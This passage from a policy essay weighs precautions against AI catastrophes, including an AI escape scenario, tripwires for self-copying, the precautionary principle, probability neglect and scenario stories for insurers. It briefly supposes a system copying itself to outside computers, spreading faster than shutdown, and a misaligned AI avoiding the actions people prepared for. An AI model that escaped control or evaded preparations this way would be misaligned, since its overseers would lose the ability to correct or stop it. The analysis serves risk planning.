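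| Policy | A. Attack on power grids | B. Pandemic | C. Handover of decisions | D. Escape | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups: spare grid equipment, and staff who can work without AI | Power returns sooner | Hospitals cope slightly better | People can still take decisions back | People can switch off more computers without losing essential services | Modest cost, with some benefit in storms and ordinary failures |
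| Capacity to make new vaccines within weeks | No help | Far fewer deaths | No help | No help, unless the system uses a disease | High cost, with some benefit against natural diseases |
| Strict government control over who may build the most powerful AI | Some help, if attackers need the newest models | Some help, if attackers need the newest models | Little help, because mediocre systems may be enough | A lot of help, if every country enforces it | High cost, because people lose useful AI |

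The backups help at least a little in every scenario and waste little money if no catastrophe happens, so the minister could reasonably start with them. But they wouldn't stop an escaped system that was far more capable than people. To prepare for that, she could agree now to tighten control of the most powerful AI if testers see a particular sign, such as a system copying itself to outside computers and continuing to run there. Under a rule of this kind, OpenAI adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

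A trigger works only if the sign appears early enough to act on. In scenario D, the system spreads faster than anyone can shut it down, so the first successful copy might be the start of the catastrophe instead of a warning. Lempert and colleagues also caution that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to postpone hard choices. The minister should therefore choose a sign that would appear well before the danger, and write down the sign and the response in advance.

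Analysts also judge likelihood when they choose which futures to include. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it, and they would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one. If the institute added the planet-cooling AI to its table, all three policies might fail. Analysts can remove such a future if it looks implausible on closer inspection, but that is effectively a judgement about likelihood. By the end, the decision-makers should know which futures their choice treats as unimportant. For a minister who buys only the backups, these include the worst versions of D. Her choice still implies a probability, but she has stated her judgement where other people can challenge it.

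### Precautions have risks too

Many people would act on such a scenario by applying the precautionary principle. In its mild form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strict form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

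The mild form is easy to accept, but the minister still has to work out which measures are cost-effective. The strict form clearly forbids building the system in scenario D, since nobody can show that an AI system far more capable than people would stay under control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own, which can also be catastrophic. A ban on powerful AI might prevent an escape, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, or leave the most powerful systems to a country that ignores the ban. Nobody can show that the ban is safe either, so the strict form forbids both building powerful AI and banning it.

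One reply is to restrict the principle to irreversible harm. If a developer delays a system for six months to test whether it can escape, the developer loses money and the public waits longer for the benefits, but the developer can still release the system afterwards. If people permanently lose control, they can't correct the mistake. The delay therefore takes priority, even though nobody has stated a probability.

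This is a good argument for the delay, because most of the harm from delaying is reversible. It is much weaker for a permanent ban, because deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure are irreversible, and a government with sole control of powerful AI might never give it up. Short delays can also accumulate, since the argument for the first six months works equally well for the next six, and twenty such delays amount to a ten-year ban. To decide when to stop, someone has to compare the harm of another delay with the danger it removes, and the threshold calculation is one way of doing that.

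### Ignoring a probability that is there

Readers may also overreact to a remote scenario because it frightens them. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is.

His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The outcome was a $20 penalty for some people and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 at a 1 per cent chance and $18 at a 99 per cent chance, roughly in line with the expected loss. The probability made much less difference to what people would pay to avoid the shock.

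People can be insensitive to small probabilities even without strong emotions. In one study that Sunstein cites, people would pay the same average insurance premium for a risk of 1 in 100,000 as for a risk of 1 in 10 million. In another, people offered only 20 per cent more for a safety measure that prevented three times as many serious injuries. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and Sunstein thinks people may respond more to probability in real markets.

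Printing a number beside each scenario may not reduce readers' fear, because the people in these experiments were given the numbers and neglected them. A reader who is frightened by scenario D may be just as frightened if the institute adds "0.1 per cent". Reassurance in words may not help either. Sunstein reports studies in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more concerned, even when most of the discussion consisted of apparently trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny.

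People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. In another study Sunstein cites, 90 per cent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that comes to about 1 per cent. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests that a vivid worst case can correct this complacency, because people who focus on a disaster are likely to try to avoid it. The same story about an escaped AI could therefore improve a complacent reader's judgement and worsen an anxious reader's.

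*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) warns that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A practical remedy is to show readers what the precautions cost. Sunstein expects people to give more weight to probability when they can see what they lose by ignoring it. He mentions a study of airport security in which frequent travellers, who bear more of the burden, would give up less money and time to reduce the risk of an air disaster. The institute could print the price of each precaution, and its threshold, below the scenario.

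Sunstein's criticism applies mainly to people who have a probability and ignore it. He allows that when nobody can assign one, people "might do well to focus on the worst case". That exception covers much of what worries people about advanced AI. But focusing on the worst case can lead the minister to pay 700 for a precaution that breaks even only at a probability of 87.5 per cent, so the exception needs a limit on cost.

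### Stories first, then figures

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and his co-authors, treats listing scenarios as only half the work. It proposes that an agency write a detailed story of one catastrophe and give it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how large the losses would be. The agency then combines these estimates with figures for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on the next story.

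The model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, insurers had to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular date, and that the wind carries the contamination about 10 kilometres. They estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical expenses, even though no such attack had ever happened anywhere.

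Carpenter and his co-authors use a mathematical model to show what an analyst misses without such stories. Suppose a certain kind of attack happens once a century on average and causes a loss of 1,000 each time, so the expected loss is 10 a year. An analyst who has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it unaided will underestimate the loss by 0.7 × 10, or 7 a year, on average.

The benefit depends on the model's assumption that the underwriters' errors cancel out. If they put the frequency ten times too high, the exercise replaces an average underestimate of 7 with an overestimate of 90. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the exercise can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens. As a safeguard, it proposes keeping the writers and underwriters apart, so that sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This makes sense because the writers may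 come to expect the catastrophe they imagine, as the baseball fans came to expect their imaginary victory, but the story may persuade the underwriters too.

The terrorism exercise is also a precedent for only part of the proposal, because insurers were asked to estimate losses, not probabilities. A precise story helps an insurer estimate losses because the insurer can look up which of its customers are near that street corner. It helps much less with probability, because the chance of a bomb at exactly that corner and time is practically zero. A useful probability would have to cover a class of similar attacks.

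The proposal has other limits that matter for AI. Carpenter and his co-authors warn that governments shouldn't respond to the worst imaginable story with the most restrictive rule available. They also point out that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose ones nobody has imagined, so some stories may have to stay secret. Outsiders then couldn't check them for mistakes or notice what was missing.

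The institute could estimate the losses first and add probabilities only when someone can defend them. For scenario A, underwriters could estimate the damage from a blackout of several weeks, with and without spare equipment. The minister could then calculate her threshold from those two estimates and the price of the equipment. For scenarios C and D, the underwriters would have to put a monetary value on a permanent loss of human control, for which no insurer has ever paid a claim.
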